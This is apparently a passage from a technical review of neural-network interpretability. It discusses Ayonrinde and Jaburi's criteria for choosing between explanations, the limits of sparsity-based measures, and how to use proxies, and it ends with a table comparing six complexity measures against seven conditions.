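Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask how to choose between competing explanations of the same network. Drawing on the philosophy of science, they list "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. An explanation must first describe a chain of causes inside the network and make testable predictions. Among explanations that do both, they give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness (success at predicting new observations) and being hard to vary.

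Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate the need for simplicity with a list of every calculation that a network performs on an input. The list is accurate, testable and causal, but it compresses nothing and gives no new predictions. Their framework has three forms of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, its description length, and the length of the shortest program that could produce the explanation. Counting active latents is an example of the first form, which they consider weak because it counts a very complicated thing the same as a very simple one.

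An explanation is hard to vary if any small change makes it worse. They define this as a local maximum of

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. With complexity measured in bits, this is the total from the MDL principle with its sign reversed. The description "active on digits except in dates" was hard to vary in this sense, at least compared with the two alternatives, because both a shorter and a longer description gave a higher total. So this virtue is less independent of description length than its name suggests.

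Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that use the same parts to account for many observations, and explanations that appeal to general laws. They find that explanations from circuit studies usually do neither, since researchers tend to explain one task at a time. They consider compact proofs promising because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. These ratings are their own judgements, though, and Jaburi also worked on the proofs for reordering networks.

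They also say that replacing L0 with description length solved the problem of unwanted feature splitting. That claim seems too strong, because whether the description gets shorter depends on the code, and the most compact dictionaries in Mencattini and colleagues' artificial data still mixed concepts. More generally, the framework has no fixed rule for weighing the virtues, so when one explanation is simpler and another predicts more, the choice depends on what the reader wants to do with the explanation.

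### When the network's concepts have a different form

A more basic objection applies to any criterion that favours a particular form, such as few active features or few connections. The concepts a network needs may not have that form. Forcing them into it may make the network perform worse, or store the same information in some other way that we can't read. A small decision tree, for example, is easy to follow, but the tree-based models that perform well often combine hundreds of trees, and nobody can see at a glance how they reach an answer.

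A failed attempt also gives little guidance about what to try next. If a network trained to be sparse is still unreadable, we learn that this kind of sparsity wasn't enough, but not what form the network's concepts take. In one informal account, someone spent months training a model of DNA to have readable neurons, hoping to find one neuron for each of two known patterns. They instead found a group of neurons, each active at a single position within the patterns. The most useful tool was a table of pairwise similarities between activations, which requires much weaker assumptions about their form than a sparse dictionary does.

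Supporters of sparse methods can reply that an assumption can be useful without being exactly right, since researchers have correctly predicted the effects of some of the latents in sparse dictionaries. On this view, researchers can add one rough constraint at a time and keep those that bring them closer to the network's own concepts. This reply is convincing only if researchers can tell whether they are getting closer. A lower count of active features can't show this when it is also the constraint.

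A proxy for interpretability can be useful even if it doesn't define interpretability. Gao and colleagues used the number of edges as a proxy, and tested their explanation of the bracket circuit separately. Training a model to minimize a proxy is riskier, because the result may have nothing to do with understanding, as with the mixed features in SAEs whose L0 is too low. It is safer to use a proxy to choose between explanations that have already passed other tests, and to stop tightening it when results on those tests get worse.

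### The measures compared

None of the six measures meets all seven conditions on its own. Weight sparsity and rank partly meet the intervention condition, because a zero weight rules out a direct influence whatever the activations are, and changing the input to a low-rank matrix along its null space doesn't affect the output. The number of active features changes between dictionaries that carry the same information. Description length can expose a random network if it includes the weights, which are hard to compress, but it may not if it covers only the activations. The entries for description length assume a code that includes the dictionary and corrections for any errors. Only weight sparsity has some direct support from readers, which comes from an experiment on the last layer of an image classifier.

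| Condition | Active-feature count | Weight sparsity | Rank | Bit-width | Description length | Proof length, with its guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States what it covers and keeps | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Holds under intervention | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Counts the whole description | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can't be met by moving complexity | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
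| Unchanged by rewrites, or justifies a basis | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Gives random networks and nonsense tasks poor marks | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Predicts how well readers do | Untested | Partly | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
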